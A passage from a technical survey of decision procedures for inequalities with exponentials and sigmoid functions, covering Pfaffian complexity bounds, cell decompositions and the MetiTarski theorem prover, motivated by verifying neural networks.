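A sentence that combines the constant e with e^x for a variable x is harder. Some such sentences can be rewritten. For example, e^x ≥ e·x is equivalent to e^(x−1) ≥ x, which contains a single exponential with an integer polynomial as its exponent. No such shift removes e from the inequality between the sigmoid and its tangent at x = 1, so neither fragment covers that inequality as written.

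It is also unclear how tight the bounds are. The only known lower bound for integer powers comes from existential polynomial sentences (those with only "there exists" quantifiers), which are decidable in polynomial space, far below exponential space. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti leave open whether existential sentences are decidable for some pair of unrelated bases. The known undecidability proof for two bases uses formulas whose quantifiers alternate three times, so it does not settle the existential case.

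## What do algorithms for semi-Pfaffian sets guarantee?

The procedures with proven running times allow one exponential or one base, but a network with ten hidden neurons normally contains ten unrelated exponentials. Askold Khovanskii's theory of Pfaffian functions, from the end of the 1970s, covers any number of exponentials and limits how complicated their solution sets can be. Andrei Gabrielov and Nicolai Vorobjov used it to build algorithms that split these sets into simple pieces. Most of the algorithms rely on a subroutine that decides whether a set is empty, which is usually the question we want to answer about a network.

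### Pfaffian chains

A Pfaffian chain of length r is a list of functions f₁, …, f_r of the variables x₁, …, x_n in which every partial derivative of f_j is a polynomial in the variables and f₁, …, f_j. The degree α of the chain is the highest degree of these polynomials. A Pfaffian function of degree β is a polynomial of degree β in the variables and the chain functions.

The function e^x forms a chain of length 1 and degree 1, because it is its own derivative. The logarithm needs a chain of length 2 on the positive numbers, 1/x followed by ln x. This chain has degree 2 because the derivative of 1/x is −(1/x)². The cosine is Pfaffian on every bounded interval but not on the whole line, because it has infinitely many zeros there. Gabrielov and Vorobjov, in *Complexity of Computations with Pfaffian and Noetherian Functions*, write cos x as a polynomial of degree m in cos(x/m), so β grows with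 the length of the interval.

The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so it is a chain of length 1 and degree 2. In a network with one hidden layer, neuron j computes f_j = σ(w_j·x + b_j), and the derivative of f_j with respect to an input is a weight times f_j(1 − f_j). So h hidden neurons form a chain of length h and degree 2, and the network's output is a Pfaffian function with β = 1. In a deeper network, every neuron adds 1 to the length and every layer adds 2 to the degree. For example, if f₁ = σ(x) and f₂ = σ(4f₁ − 2), the derivative of f₂ is 4f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂), which has degree 4.

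### Khovanskii's bound

Suppose that n Pfaffian equations in n unknowns have degrees β₁, …, β_n and share a chain of length r and degree α. Khovanskii proved that the number of non-degenerate solutions, those where the matrix of first derivatives is invertible, is at most

2^(r(r−1)/2) · β₁⋯β_n · (β₁ + … + β_n − n + min{n, r}·α + 1)^r.

For r = 0, only the product β₁⋯β_n remains, which is Bézout's bound for polynomial equations.

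The proof removes one function of the chain at a time, as the equation σ(x) = 1/2 + x/5 illustrates. Replacing σ(x) with a new variable y gives the line y = 1/2 + x/5, and the solutions are the points where this line crosses the graph of σ. The graph has slope y(1 − y). The line is at least as steep as the graph where it crosses from below to above, and at most as steep where it crosses from above to below. Neighbouring crossings go in opposite directions, so somewhere between them on the line, y(1 − y) must equal 1/5, the line's slope. This is a version of Rolle's theorem, and the new condition contains no sigmoid. It holds at two points on the line, x ≈ ±1.118, so the line crosses the graph at most three times. Khovanskii's formula gives the same bound (n = r = β = 1 and α = 2), and the line does cross three times, as repeated differentiation showed earlier.

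Lotz and Natarajan (2026), in *Khovanskiĭ's Bézout-type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions*, carry out the same step for any number of equations. They replace the last chain function, f_r, with a new variable. The n equations then describe a curve in n + 1 dimensions, and the original solutions are the points where this curve crosses the graph of f_r. Somewhere between neighbouring crossings, a determinant of first derivatives must be zero. The derivatives of f_r are polynomials in f_r and the earlier functions, so the new variable can replace f_r in the determinant too. This leaves n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns with a chain of length r − 1. After r rounds, the equations are all polynomial and Bézout's bound applies.

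To handle curves that run off to infinity, Lotz and Natarajan add the equation of a large sphere, which closes the curves up. They also set the determinant equal to a small non-zero number instead of 0, so that the new solutions are again non-degenerate. Each round adds an equation whose degree is roughly the sum of all the earlier degrees, so this sum roughly doubles each time, which produces the factor 2^(r(r−1)/2).

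### Two inputs and ten neurons

For a network with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, we might want to know how many local maxima and minima the output can have. At each of them, both partial derivatives are zero. The partial derivatives are polynomials of degree 2 in the ten chain functions, so n = 2, r = 10, α = 2 and β₁ = β₂ = 2. Khovanskii's bound is

2^45 · 2 · 2 · (2 + 2 − 2 + 4 + 1)^10 = 2^45 · 4 · 7^10,

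or about 4.0 × 10²².

If the ten neurons feed two outputs and each output has to equal a given number, the equations have degree 1 and the bound is 2^45 · 5^10, about 3.4 × 10²⁰. The bound depends on the choice of chain. We could describe this network with the ten exponentials e^(−w_j·x − b_j), which form a chain of degree 1, but clearing the denominators raises the degree of each equation to 10, and the bound becomes 5.9 × 10²⁸ for the same solutions.

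These bounds hold for all weights, however large they are and whether or not they are rational, so no sigmoid network can oscillate forever as the sine does. They are of little use for deciding when to stop a search, though. A program that has found five non-degenerate critical points would have to find about 4.0 × 10²² more before it could stop on the basis of the bound, which would take over a million years at a billion points per second. The bound also doesn't show where the solutions are or how close together they can be. In the example with the line, a search can stop after three crossings because the bound is attained, but that is exceptional. The two-layer network σ(4σ(x) − 2) also meets that line three times, but its bound is 50.

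The bound is more impressive for polynomials with few terms but high degree. If n polynomials in n variables contain m different monomials in total, substituting x_i = e^(u_i) turns the monomials into a chain of m exponentials. The number of non-degenerate solutions with all coordinates positive is then at most 2^(m(m−1)/2)·(n + 1)^m, whatever the degrees. For x^1000001 − 5x² + 1 = 0, this bound is 64, while Bézout's is 1,000,001. The equation has two such solutions.

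Khovanskii's bound counts only nondegenerate solutions, so it leaves out cases such as the point where the sigmoid touches its tangent 1/2 + x/4. A related bound includes degenerate solutions by limiting the number of connected pieces of the solution set. Its proof squares the equations, adds a small perturbation that turns the solution set into a smooth closed surface, and counts the points on this surface where the gradient has a chosen direction. Lotz and Natarajan's version of the bound implies that the curve N(x) = t, where the two-input, ten-neuron network outputs t, has at most 3 · 2^76 connected pieces, or about 2.3 × 10²³.

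### Splitting a set into smooth pieces

A semi-Pfaffian set consists of all points in the domain of a chain that satisfy a combination of equations and inequalities between Pfaffian functions. The inputs for which a sigmoid network exceeds an output limit form such a set, so verifying that the network stays within the limit means deciding whether the set is empty.

Gabrielov and Vorobjov, in *Complexity of Stratifications of Semi-Pfaffian Sets*, give an algorithm that splits a semi-Pfaffian set into strata. These are smooth pieces, such as isolated points or curves without corners or crossings. For example, the graph of the sigmoid and its tangent at 0 together form the set where

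f(x, y) = (y − σ(x))·(y − 1/2 − x/4)

is zero. Wherever a first derivative of f is non-zero, the set is a smooth curve. Both first derivatives vanish only where both factors are zero. In outline, the algorithm therefore writes down two formulas, one for the points with a non-zero first derivative and one for the points without. The second formula describes the single point (0, 1/2). If the line had been y = 2, which the sigmoid never reaches, the second formula would have looked much the same but described the empty set.

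In general, the points where all first derivatives vanish can form a complicated set, which the algorithm splits further using higher derivatives. A theorem of Gabrielov limits the order of derivatives it needs. If a Pfaffian function and all its derivatives up to that order are zero at a point, the function is zero throughout a neighbourhood of that point. Khovanskii's formula gives an order of 8 in this example, although the second derivatives are enough here.

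The algorithm also has to group points by the signs of all the functions in the formula. With s functions there are 3^s combinations of positive, negative and zero, but usually only a few occur. If 20 functions compare the same network output with 20 different limits, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, but at most 41 are possible, because the output either equals one of the limits or lies in one of the 21 intervals they separate. With a subroutine that recognises impossible combinations, the algorithm can add the functions one by one and discard these combinations as they arise, which takes at most 1,200 calls to the subroutine in this example.

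In the bounds, B = (α + β + 1)^((r+1)^O(n)). In the last row, the algorithm projects a set from m + n dimensions to n, and d is the dimension of the projection.

| Task | Needs an emptiness test? | Bound on the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth pieces, some possibly empty | No | 3^s · s^(n+1) · B |
| Smooth pieces without the empty ones | Yes | s^(n+r) · B |
| Cylindrical decomposition | Yes | s^((r+m+n)^O(d)) · (α + β)^((r+m+n)^O(d(m+dn))) |

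For a fixed number of variables and a fixed chain length, splitting a set using the emptiness test takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of functions and their degrees. The number of steps grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For two inputs and ten neurons, with α = 2 and β = 1, B is about 7 × 10⁷² even if the constant hidden in O(n) is 1.

An algorithm can also compute the closure of a set, meaning the set plus its missing boundary points, without an emptiness test. To check whether a point y is in the closure, it replaces each function with its Taylor polynomial at y. The coefficients are polynomials in y and the values of the chain functions at y, so ordinary quantifier elimination for polynomials can finish the computation. The order of the Taylor polynomials must be high enough to preserve the shape of the set near y. For equations of degree 1 with two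 inputs and ten neurons, Gabrielov and Vorobjov prescribe an order above 2^154 (about 2 × 10⁴⁶).

### Projections and cells

A formula with "there exists" describes the projection of a set onto a space with fewer variables. The projection of a set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities can also be defined by them, without quantifiers, which is why Tarski's method works. The projection of a semi-Pfaffian set is called sub-Pfaffian, and it may have no description without quantifiers.

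Osgood's counterexample is the surface of points (x, y, z) for which some u between 0 and 1 satisfies y = xu and z = xe^u. Suppose a function with a convergent Taylor series at the origin is zero on this surface near the origin. If P is the sum of the terms of degree k in the series, then x^k·P(1, u, e^u) = 0 for all small x and all u between 0 and 1. Since u and e^u satisfy no polynomial identity, P is zero for every k. The function is therefore zero everywhere near the origin, so no equation between Pfaffian functions defined there can describe the surface.

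Gabrielov and Vorobjov's *Complexity of cylindrical decompositions of sub-Pfaffian sets* gives an algorithm for cylindrical decomposition that keeps the quantifiers and describes each cell as a projection. The sets must be restricted, meaning they lie in a closed cube on which all the functions are defined. A network query over a bounded box of inputs satisfies this condition.

As with polynomials, the algorithm works down through the dimensions and then back up. A sphere of radius 1/√2 in three dimensions projects to a disc in the plane. The edge of the disc is a circle, the projection of the points where the sphere folds over. This circle folds over at x₁ = ±1/√2, so the algorithm cuts the x₁-axis at these two numbers. It then stacks cells over each part of the axis. There are five over the middle interval: the two arcs of the circle, the region between them, and the regions above and below.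 There is one cell over each outer interval and three over each cut point, which makes 13 in total. For general sets, the algorithm uses the emptiness test to count the points over each cell.

A decomposition into cells also yields the complement of a set, since the complement consists of the remaining cells. Formulas about restricted sets can therefore use "not", and with it "for all". Vorobjov (2026), in *An exponential Łojasiewicz inequality for semi-Pfaffian sets*, notes that sub-Pfaffian sets without the restriction are not known to be as well behaved. Wilkie's theorem shows that they are when the formulas use only the exponential function. One difficulty is that functions can approach zero very quickly at the edge of their domain, as e^(−1/x) does when x falls towards 0. Vorobjov proves limits on how fast this can happen, in terms of exponentials nested to a depth equal to the length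 of the chain.

### Bounds that stay polynomial in the degree

Formulas with several quantifiers require repeated decomposition. In the older algorithm, the number of variables in a cell's description can grow with the degree of the input, so the next decomposition starts from more variables and the bound is no longer polynomial in the degree. The algorithm may also have to rotate the coordinates, which mixes variables that belong to different quantifiers.

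Binyamini and Vorobjov (2020), in *Effective cylindrical cell decompositions for restricted sub-Pfaffian sets*, removed both problems by allowing a description to pick out one connected component of a semi-Pfaffian set. For instance, the function 5 + 2x + (2x − 5)e^x has three roots, and each root is its own component, so no further inequalities are needed to separate them. With this convention, there is always a decomposition in the original coordinates whose number of cells and degrees are polynomial in the degree of the input, for a fixed number of variables and pattern of quantifiers. The same holds after any fixed number of repetitions.

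This is of limited help for neural networks because Binyamini and Vorobjov fix the Pfaffian chain in advance, and each additional neuron lengthens the chain and changes the constants in the bound. The bound is polynomial in the degree of the formulas built on a given set of neurons, but it is usually the number of neurons that grows. Using the description on a computer would also require a method for finding connected components, and the only one Binyamini and Vorobjov know relies on the older decomposition.

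According to *Rolle models in the real and complex world* (2023), this result was the main motivation for the theory of sharply o-minimal structures. A structure is o-minimal if every set of real numbers that its formulas define is a finite union of points and intervals. In a sharply o-minimal structure, each set also has a format and a degree, and for a fixed format its complexity grows at most polynomially with the degree. *Wilkie's conjecture for Pfaffian structures* (2022) explains that the restricted Pfaffian functions have cell decompositions with such bounds. *Sharply o-minimal structures and sharp cellular decomposition* (2022) leaves open whether every sharply o-minimal structure has them. *Log-Noetherian functions* (2024) extends Gabrielov and Vorobjov's approach to chains whose equations have more general coefficients than polynomials. *Complex cells in sharply o-minimal structures*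 (2026) lists, among its consequences, sharp o-minimality for the real numbers with the unrestricted exponential function. All this work limits the number and complexity of the pieces of a set, but it doesn't provide a test for whether a particular piece is empty.

### The real-number machine and its oracle

Gabrielov and Vorobjov count steps on a real-number machine, also called a Blum–Shub–Smale machine. Each memory cell holds an exact real number, and adding, multiplying or comparing two numbers takes one step. If someone stored ln 2 and ln 3 in the machine, it could check whether their product is 0.7615 with one multiplication and one comparison. But it could not compute ln 2 from rational numbers, because finitely many additions, multiplications and divisions of rational numbers produce only rational numbers, and ln 2 is irrational.

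Even this machine therefore cannot handle exponentials on its own, so Gabrielov and Vorobjov give it an oracle that correctly decides whether a system of Pfaffian equations and inequalities has a solution. They do not specify how the oracle works. Their paper on cylindrical decompositions counts each call as one step, while the earlier paper on stratification keeps the oracle's running time as a separate factor.

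Exact arithmetic is the smaller of the two idealisations. If the functions are polynomials in the variables and one exponential, with integer coefficients, the stratification algorithm produces formulas that also have integer coefficients. Gabrielov and Vorobjov show that the number of digits in these coefficients grows only polynomially with the number of digits in the input, so an ordinary computer can store them exactly.

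The oracle matters far more. Whether 2σ(x) − σ(2x − 1) reaches 3/4 for some x between 0 and 1 is a question about a system of inequalities, so the machine answers it with one call to the oracle, as it would for a network with a million neurons. The step count for a verification query is therefore unrelated to the time a real computer would need.

*Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* bounds the number of steps needed to decide whether some x satisfies a formula in x and e^x, both with and without an oracle for signs at algebraic numbers. With the oracle, the bound is a polynomial in the number and degrees of the functions. For the function 2 + x + (x − 2)e^x from the tangent inequality, it is roughly 3^13, or 1.6 million steps, if we ignore constants and logarithms. The corresponding bound without the oracle is about 6 × 10⁵⁷ steps, almost all of which are for determining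 the signs that the oracle would supply.

### What supplying the oracle would require

If a system of equations and non-strict inequalities has no solution in a bounded, closed box, every point of the box violates some condition by at least a fixed positive margin. A program can prove this by cutting the box into ever smaller parts and evaluating the functions with controlled error. If the system has a solution that survives small changes to the coefficients, a numerical search can find and confirm it. The remaining systems have solutions, but an arbitrarily small change to the coefficients could remove them. One example is the system σ(x) = 1/2 + x/4, σ(x) ≥ 1/2 and σ(x) ≤ 1/2 on a box around 0. A system with more equations than unknowns, like the one for ln 2 · ln 3, would be another if it had a solution. An oracle must answer in these cases too, so it must contain a complete zero test.

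Pfaffian theory does give a lower limit on how slowly a function can leave zero. By the Łojasiewicz inequality, a Pfaffian function f satisfies

|f(x)| ≥ C·(distance from x to the nearest zero of f)^q

near its zeros, where C is positive and q has an explicit upper bound. For f(x) = 1/2 + x/4 − σ(x), the bound on q is 6. The true value is 3, since f(x) is approximately x³/48 near 0. This looks like the missing gap between zero and the smallest non-zero value, but the theorem does not give the value of C or the size of the neighbourhood. It also describes f only near an existing zero, while the oracle has to determine whether there is one.

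Whether an algorithm can serve as the oracle depends on the functions. No algorithm works for the general definition, which allows arbitrary real constants. For example, c·e^x is Pfaffian for every real number c and has a zero only if c = 0, but no algorithm can decide whether c = 0 given only a program for c's digits. For exponential polynomials with integer coefficients, Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm supplies the oracle if Schanuel's conjecture is true. An unconditional algorithm would settle Tarski's problem. In 1995, Gabrielov and Vorobjov wrote that it was unclear whether the consistency of arbitrary Pfaffian systems was decidable. They named polynomials in the variables and a single exponential e^h, with h a fixed polynomial, as a class that needs no oracle.

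With one variable and a chain of length 1, the algorithm in *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* needs a much weaker oracle, which only has to determine the sign of F(a, φ(a)). Here φ is the function in the chain, F is a polynomial with integer coefficients and a is an algebraic number. If φ is the sigmoid, Lindemann's theorem gives a way to test whether F(a, φ(a)) is zero, because σ(a) is transcendental for every algebraic a except 0.

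## How does MetiTarski prove inequalities by replacing functions with polynomial bounds?

If a network's output stays clearly below its limit, an approximation can prove it without an exact zero test, provided the error is small and in a known direction. The MetiTarski prover, developed at the University of Cambridge, uses such approximations. It replaces exponentials, logarithms and sines with polynomial or rational bounds, and accepts any number of these functions, nested or not (Akbarpour and Paulson, 2010).

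The idea arose from Jeremy Avigad's trouble with trivial inequalities involving logarithms. Paulson (2022), in *MetiTarski*, recalls that Avigad, who completed a computer-checked proof of the prime number theorem in 2004, had lost a great deal of time on them. Muñoz and Lester, in *Real Number Calculations and Theorem Proving*, had already formally proved upper and lower bounds for the common functions, and they combined these bounds by interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. This was too crude for Avigad's problems because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of x as unrelated, so for x between 0 and 1 it places x − x anywhere between −1 and 1. Akbarpour and Paulson therefore kept the bounds but passed the resulting inequalities to a polynomial decision procedure. Their first procedure could not handle degrees above about six, so they moved to QEPCAD,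 a program for cylindrical algebraic decomposition.

### The tangent inequality from two bounds

The inequality σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4 for x ≥ 0 shows how the method works. Multiplying both sides by 4(1 + e^(−x)), which is positive, gives

(2 + x)(1 + e^(−x)) ≥ 4.

The factor 2 + x is positive, so replacing e^(−x) with something smaller makes the left-hand side smaller. If the inequality still holds after the replacement, it holds for the sigmoid.

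The Taylor polynomials of e^x supply suitable bounds, because those of odd degree never exceed e^x for any real x. With degree 5, e^(−x) is at least 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + x⁴/24 − x⁵/120. Substituting this and subtracting 4 leaves

x³(1/6 − x/12 + x²/40 − x³/120) ≥ 0.

The expression in brackets decreases from 1/6 at x = 0 to 1/30 at x = 2 and reaches zero near x = 2.36, so the inequality holds on [0, 2]. For x ≥ 2, the simpler bound e^(−x) ≥ 0 is enough, because it makes the left-hand side of the original inequality at least 2 + x, which is at least 4.

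Polynomials of lower degree don't work as well. Degree 1 reduces the inequality to −x² ≥ 0, which is false for every positive x. Degree 3 reduces it to x³(1 − x)/6 ≥ 0, which holds only on [0, 1] and leaves a gap between 1 and 2. Near 0, the two sides of the original inequality differ by about x³/6, so the bound for e^(−x) has to be correct up to the x³ term, and the degree 1 bound is already wrong at x².

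The exact proof from the single-exponential procedure takes three lines and needs no case split or choice of bounds. The same procedure refutes the inequality with the flatter line 1/2 + x/5, which a proof by bounds cannot do. But it allows only one exponentiated variable, while bounds can replace ten different exponentials as easily as one.

### Bounds for the exponential and where they hold

A prover needs a small, fixed collection of bounds, since every additional one enlarges the search. Some of MetiTarski's come from Taylor series and others from continued fractions, which are nested fractions such as 1 + x/(1 − x/(2 + …)). Cutting a continued fraction off after finitely many steps gives a ratio of two polynomials, called an approximant. These are some of the bounds for e^x that MetiTarski has used:

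| Bound for e^x | Direction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lower | all x |
| 1 + x | lower | all x |
| 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120 | lower | all x |
| 6/(6 − 6x + 3x² − x³) | upper | x < 1.60 |
| 2304/(48 − 24x + 6x² − x³)² | upper | x < 3.19 |
| Third approximant, (120 + 60x + 12x² + x³)/(120 − 60x + 12x² − x³) | lower | x ≤ 0 |
| The same | upper | 0 ≤ x < 4.64 |
| Fifth approximant | upper | 0 ≤ x < 7.29 |

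Without the zero bound, MetiTarski could not prove that e^x is positive, because the other lower bounds become negative for large negative x.

No upper bound in the table covers all positive x, because e^x eventually outgrows every ratio of polynomials. Each bound stays above e^x until its denominator reaches zero, where the bound goes to infinity, and it is useless beyond that point. Writing e^x as (e^(x/2))² and bounding e^(x/2) doubles the range, which is how the fifth row of the table follows from the fourth. According to *Automated Theorem Proving For Special Functions* (Paulson, 2014), the most complicated of the upper bounds is valid up to about 9.94.

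Continued fractions are usually much more accurate than Taylor bounds of similar size. At x = 1, where e^x is about 2.71828, the fourth row gives 3, while the third approximant gives 193/71, about 2.71831. One of the more elaborate approximants stays within 1.06 × 10⁻¹² of e^x between −2 and 0. Akbarpour and Paulson keep such bounds in separate files because most problems don't need them and they slow the search.

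The tangent inequality becomes much easier with the third approximant. Used as a lower bound for e^(−x), it gives

σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x(x² + 60)/(24(x² + 10)) for all x ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is at most 1/2 + x/4 if x² + 60 ≤ 6(x² + 10), which is true for every x, so there is no case split. Solving the tangent inequality for e^(−x) gives e^(−x) ≥ (2 − x)/(2 + x), whose right-hand side is the first approximant of the same continued fraction. The tangent inequality is thus the crudest bound in the family, and the third approximant gives a sharper one.

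A second layer adds little difficulty here. In the network σ(4σ(x) − 2), the outer neuron's input u = 4σ(x) − 2 is at least 0 when x ≥ 0. Applying σ(u) ≤ 1/2 + u/4 therefore bounds the output above by σ(x), and applying the same inequality to σ(x) bounds it above by 1/2 + x/4. The root-isolation procedure needed two rounds of division and differentiation to reach this result.

### How the prover finds the proof

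We chose the bounds and the split point by hand. MetiTarski makes both choices through resolution, a standard method for automatic proof by contradiction. A resolution prover negates the goal, then writes the negated goal and the known facts as clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, called literals, at least one of which must be true. The prover infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". If it infers a clause with no literals, the negated goal is impossible and the goal is proved. Akbarpour and Paulson built MetiTarski by modifying Metis, a resolution prover by Joe Hurd.

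Negating the tangent inequality gives a supposed counterexample c with c ≥ 0 and 1/(1 + e^(−c)) > 1/2 + c/4. The steps below outline how the inference rules can then refute it.

1. An axiom about division produces the clause "(1/2 + c/4)(1 + e^(−c)) < 1, or 1 + e^(−c) ≤ 0". The lower bound 0 for the exponential rules out the second alternative.
2. The prover isolates the exponential. Rearranging gives (2 + c)e^(−c) < 2 − c, and dividing by 2 + c requires a case split on its sign. The polynomial procedure eliminates the case 2 + c ≤ 0 because c ≥ 0. This leaves e^(−c) < (2 − c)/(2 + c).
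3. Replacing e^(−c) with its lower bound 0 gives 0 < (2 − c)/(2 + c), and therefore c < 2.
4. Replacing it with the degree-5 Taylor polynomial and clearing the denominator gives c³(1/6 − c/12 + c²/40 − c³/120) < 0. The polynomial procedure finds that no number from 0 up to 2 satisfies this, so no alternatives remain.

The split at 2 appears here as c < 2. The prover derives this inequality from one bound and uses it with the other, so nobody has to supply the number in advance.

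During the search, MetiTarski uses the polynomial procedure to delete literals and discard redundant clauses. For each polynomial literal in a new clause, it checks whether the literal could be true if all the other literals in the clause were false and all the known polynomial facts held. If not, it removes the literal, which brings the clause closer to being empty. A clause is redundant if, for example, it contains only c < 3 when c < 2 is already known. Keeping it would slow down every later call to the procedure.

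MetiTarski states each bound as an axiom with transitivity built in. For instance, the bound 1 + x ≤ e^x becomes "if y ≤ 1 + x, then y ≤ e^x". A general rule that a ≤ b and b ≤ c imply a ≤ c would generate an enormous number of useless clauses. Standard resolution tends to eliminate the syntactically largest expression first, which would be the long polynomial rather than the short e^x it is meant to replace. Akbarpour and Paulson therefore changed the ordering so that special functions always count as larger. They also turned off a common heuristic that considers a literal's sign when choosing which literal to work on. With 10 seconds per problem, MetiTarski proved 76 percent of the test problems without that heuristic and only 10 percent with it.

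The proofs can be roundabout. Paulson's 2014 paper goes through the proof of |e^x − 1| ≤ e^|x| − 1. For a supposed counterexample c with c < 0 and e^c < 1, the negated goal becomes e^(−c) < 2 − e^c. The bound 1 − c ≤ e^(−c) reduces this to e^c < 1 + c, which the bound 1 + c ≤ e^c turns into the contradiction 1 + c < 1 + c. So either e^c ≥ 1 or c ≥ 0. These are equivalent, but MetiTarski needs the upper bound with 2304 in its numerator, and another polynomial problem, to conclude that c ≥ 0. The two sides of the inequality are then identical, so the proof does not need an upper bound for e^x at arbitrarily large x, although the inequality seems to require one.

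Bridge and Paulson (2012), in *Case Splitting in an Automatic Theorem Prover for Real-Valued Special Functions*, added a way to treat the alternatives in a clause as separate problems. If a clause contains two inequalities with special functions, the prover tries to refute one first and moves to the other only if it succeeds. Ordinary resolution can do this too, but it produces long intermediate clauses, and its heuristics favour short ones.

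### How often it succeeds

Akbarpour and Paulson assembled the test problems themselves, at first mostly from reference works on inequalities and later from engineering. *MetiTarski*, their 2008 paper, has 179 problems, of which the program proved 68 percent in under a minute each. The 2010 journal paper has nearly 400, of which the program proved 79 percent in under 40 seconds. With a 300-second limit, the program found 314 proofs, with a median length of 50 steps and a maximum of 482.

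Bridge and Paulson tested several MetiTarski settings on 791 problems. The best setting proved 557 (70 percent) in 5 seconds, 637 (81 percent) in 60 seconds and 656 (83 percent) in 300 seconds. Without case splitting, MetiTarski proved 613 in 300 seconds. Sixty times as much computing added only 99 proofs, so if MetiTarski can't solve a problem quickly, it often can't solve it at all.

These percentages come from a collection that is not a random sample of the problems a user might have. Bridge and Paulson believe that all the problems are true, but say that many are impossible to prove by their methods. The collection also grew alongside the program, and the developers tuned the heuristics and extended the bounds on much the same problems. The figures are good evidence that the method works on textbook inequalities in one or two variables, but they provide very little evidence about sigmoid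 networks.

### Changing the polynomial procedure

When a proof takes a long time, the polynomial procedure is nearly always the cause. One problem in the 2010 paper, an arctangent inequality, took 285 seconds, of which QEPCAD used 284. Version 2.0 therefore allowed Mathematica and Z3 as alternatives to QEPCAD. Z3 is a Microsoft solver that decides whether a combination of conditions can be satisfied.

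Passmore, Paulson and de Moura (2012), in *Real Algebraic Strategies for MetiTarski Proofs*, studied what these procedures spend their time on. One example is the claim that the largest of sin x, sin(x + 4) and cos x is positive for every x between −8 and 5. The finished proof uses 62 polynomial decisions, but the search called the procedure 2,776 times. In 2,221 of these calls the conditions were consistent, so the prover could delete nothing. Mathematica took 253 seconds to run all the calls, including 185 seconds for those 2,221.

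A single point that satisfies all the conditions shows that they are consistent, and the same points often worked again. Passmore and colleagues therefore made MetiTarski store such points and test them before calling the procedure. In the example, 37 stored points would have settled 2,172 of the 2,221 useless calls. They also found that Z3 spent much of its time trying to factor polynomials, most of which have no factors. On one problem this took 89 percent of its running time, so they switched factoring off.

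They then compared QEPCAD, Mathematica, ordinary Z3 and the modified Z3 on 409 problems, leaving out those that MetiTarski could prove in less than a second. The modified Z3 was clearly ahead for time limits up to about 60 seconds. At 120 seconds all four had proved a similar number of theorems, though not the same ones. MetiTarski proved 18 theorems with only one of the four, 15 of them with Mathematica, two with the modified Z3 and one with QEPCAD. The 15 proved only with Mathematica all had at least two variables.

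The number of variables matters more than anything else. Paulson (2012), in *MetiTarski*, calls QEPCAD almost unusable beyond three variables, while Mathematica has solved problems with five and Z3 with up to nine. The nine-variable problem was to prove that two aircraft on curved paths stay a safe distance apart for ten seconds. MetiTarski proved it in 924 seconds, only six of them spent on resolution.

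For a network with one hidden layer and fixed weights, replacing the exponentials with bounds leaves only the inputs as variables. Adding neurons therefore raises the degree of the polynomials, not the number of variables. With the third approximant, each neuron becomes a cubic polynomial divided by a quadratic one, and clearing the denominators of ten neurons gives a polynomial of degree up to 21 in the inputs. The proof may also have to distinguish the signs of the pre-activations, because the approximant is a lower bound on one side of zero and an upper bound on the other. With two inputs, each neuron's pre-activation changes sign along a line, and ten lines can divide the plane into as many as 56 regions. A proof may still be possible, but the problem is very different from the textbook problems on which the success rates are based.

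### Inequalities it cannot prove

Special-function inequalities are undecidable in general because they include unrestricted sines, so some failures are unavoidable. When MetiTarski fails, it usually runs until its time limit, and it never gives a counterexample. For example, it would fail to prove the false inequality σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/5, but it might also fail to prove a true one. Early versions reported "CounterSatisfiable" when they ran out of clauses, a label that suggests the inequality is false. According to the University of Cambridge's *Release Notes* (2014), version 1.4 replaced this label with "GaveUp".

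MetiTarski is also limited by the accuracy of its bounds, because it draws them from a fixed collection and doesn't compute new ones during a proof. The continued-fraction bounds are easily accurate enough to show that the two-neuron network 2σ(x) − σ(2x − 1) stays below 3/4 on [0, 1]. If 3/4 were replaced by a number only 10⁻²⁰ above the network's maximum, the collection would be too coarse, but a program that keeps computing more digits would eventually succeed.

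Inequalities whose two sides touch are the most delicate, because the bound must be exact at the point of contact. Bridge and Paulson explain that their bounds are typically exact at a single point, x = 0 for e^x and x = 1 for ln x and √x. MetiTarski can prove the tangent inequality for the sigmoid because the two sides touch at 0. Methods that rely only on keeping numerical errors small have trouble even there. Akbarpour and Paulson note that RSolver, a constraint solver based on interval arithmetic, guarantees termination only for statements that stay true when their constants change slightly, which excludes 1 + x ≤ e^x.

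When the two sides touch elsewhere, success can depend on how the inequality is written. For example, the two sides of e^x ≥ e·x touch at x = 1, where no bound in the collection is exact, so a direct attempt will probably fail. Written as e^(x−1) ≥ x, the inequality follows from the bound 1 + t ≤ e^t with t = x − 1.

The same change of variable works for the sigmoid's tangent at x = 1, which neither the single-exponential procedure nor the fragment with powers of e accepts. Let x = 1 + t and write a for e^(−1). For x ≥ 0, which means t ≥ −1, the inequality becomes

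(1 + a·e^(−t))(1 + a + at) ≥ (1 + a)².

The Taylor bound of degree 3 for e^(−t) reduces this to

t²·((1 − a)/2 − (1 − 2a)t/6 − at²/6) ≥ 0.

This holds for all t from −1 to 1.9 and all a between 0.36 and 0.37. From t = 1.4 onwards, the bound e^(−t) ≥ 0 is enough. The proof needs e^(−1) to only two decimal places, because the contact at t = 0 is exact for every a.

MetiTarski also treats π as an unknown number in a small interval, using only the fact that it lies between 3.1415926 and 3.1415927. It can prove cos(πx) > 1 − 2x for x between 0 and 100/201, but not for x between 0 and 1/2. The two sides meet at x = 1/2, where both are zero, and the bounds on π don't fix that point exactly.

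MetiTarski cannot prove equations between special functions. To prove f(x) = g(x), it would have to show both f(x) ≤ g(x) and f(x) ≥ g(x). To show the first, it replaces f with something slightly larger and g with something slightly smaller, and the resulting inequality is false. It can at most prove that f and g differ by less than some small number.

### Control systems, circuits and aircraft

Paulson (2012) considers the program better suited to engineering than to mathematics, since its proofs are rarely elegant and engineers' inequalities often hold for no simple reason. Many come from hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a thermostat and the room it heats. If linear differential equations describe the motion, a computer algebra system can solve them, and a safety requirement then becomes an inequality with exponentials, sines and cosines. One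 example from collision avoidance is

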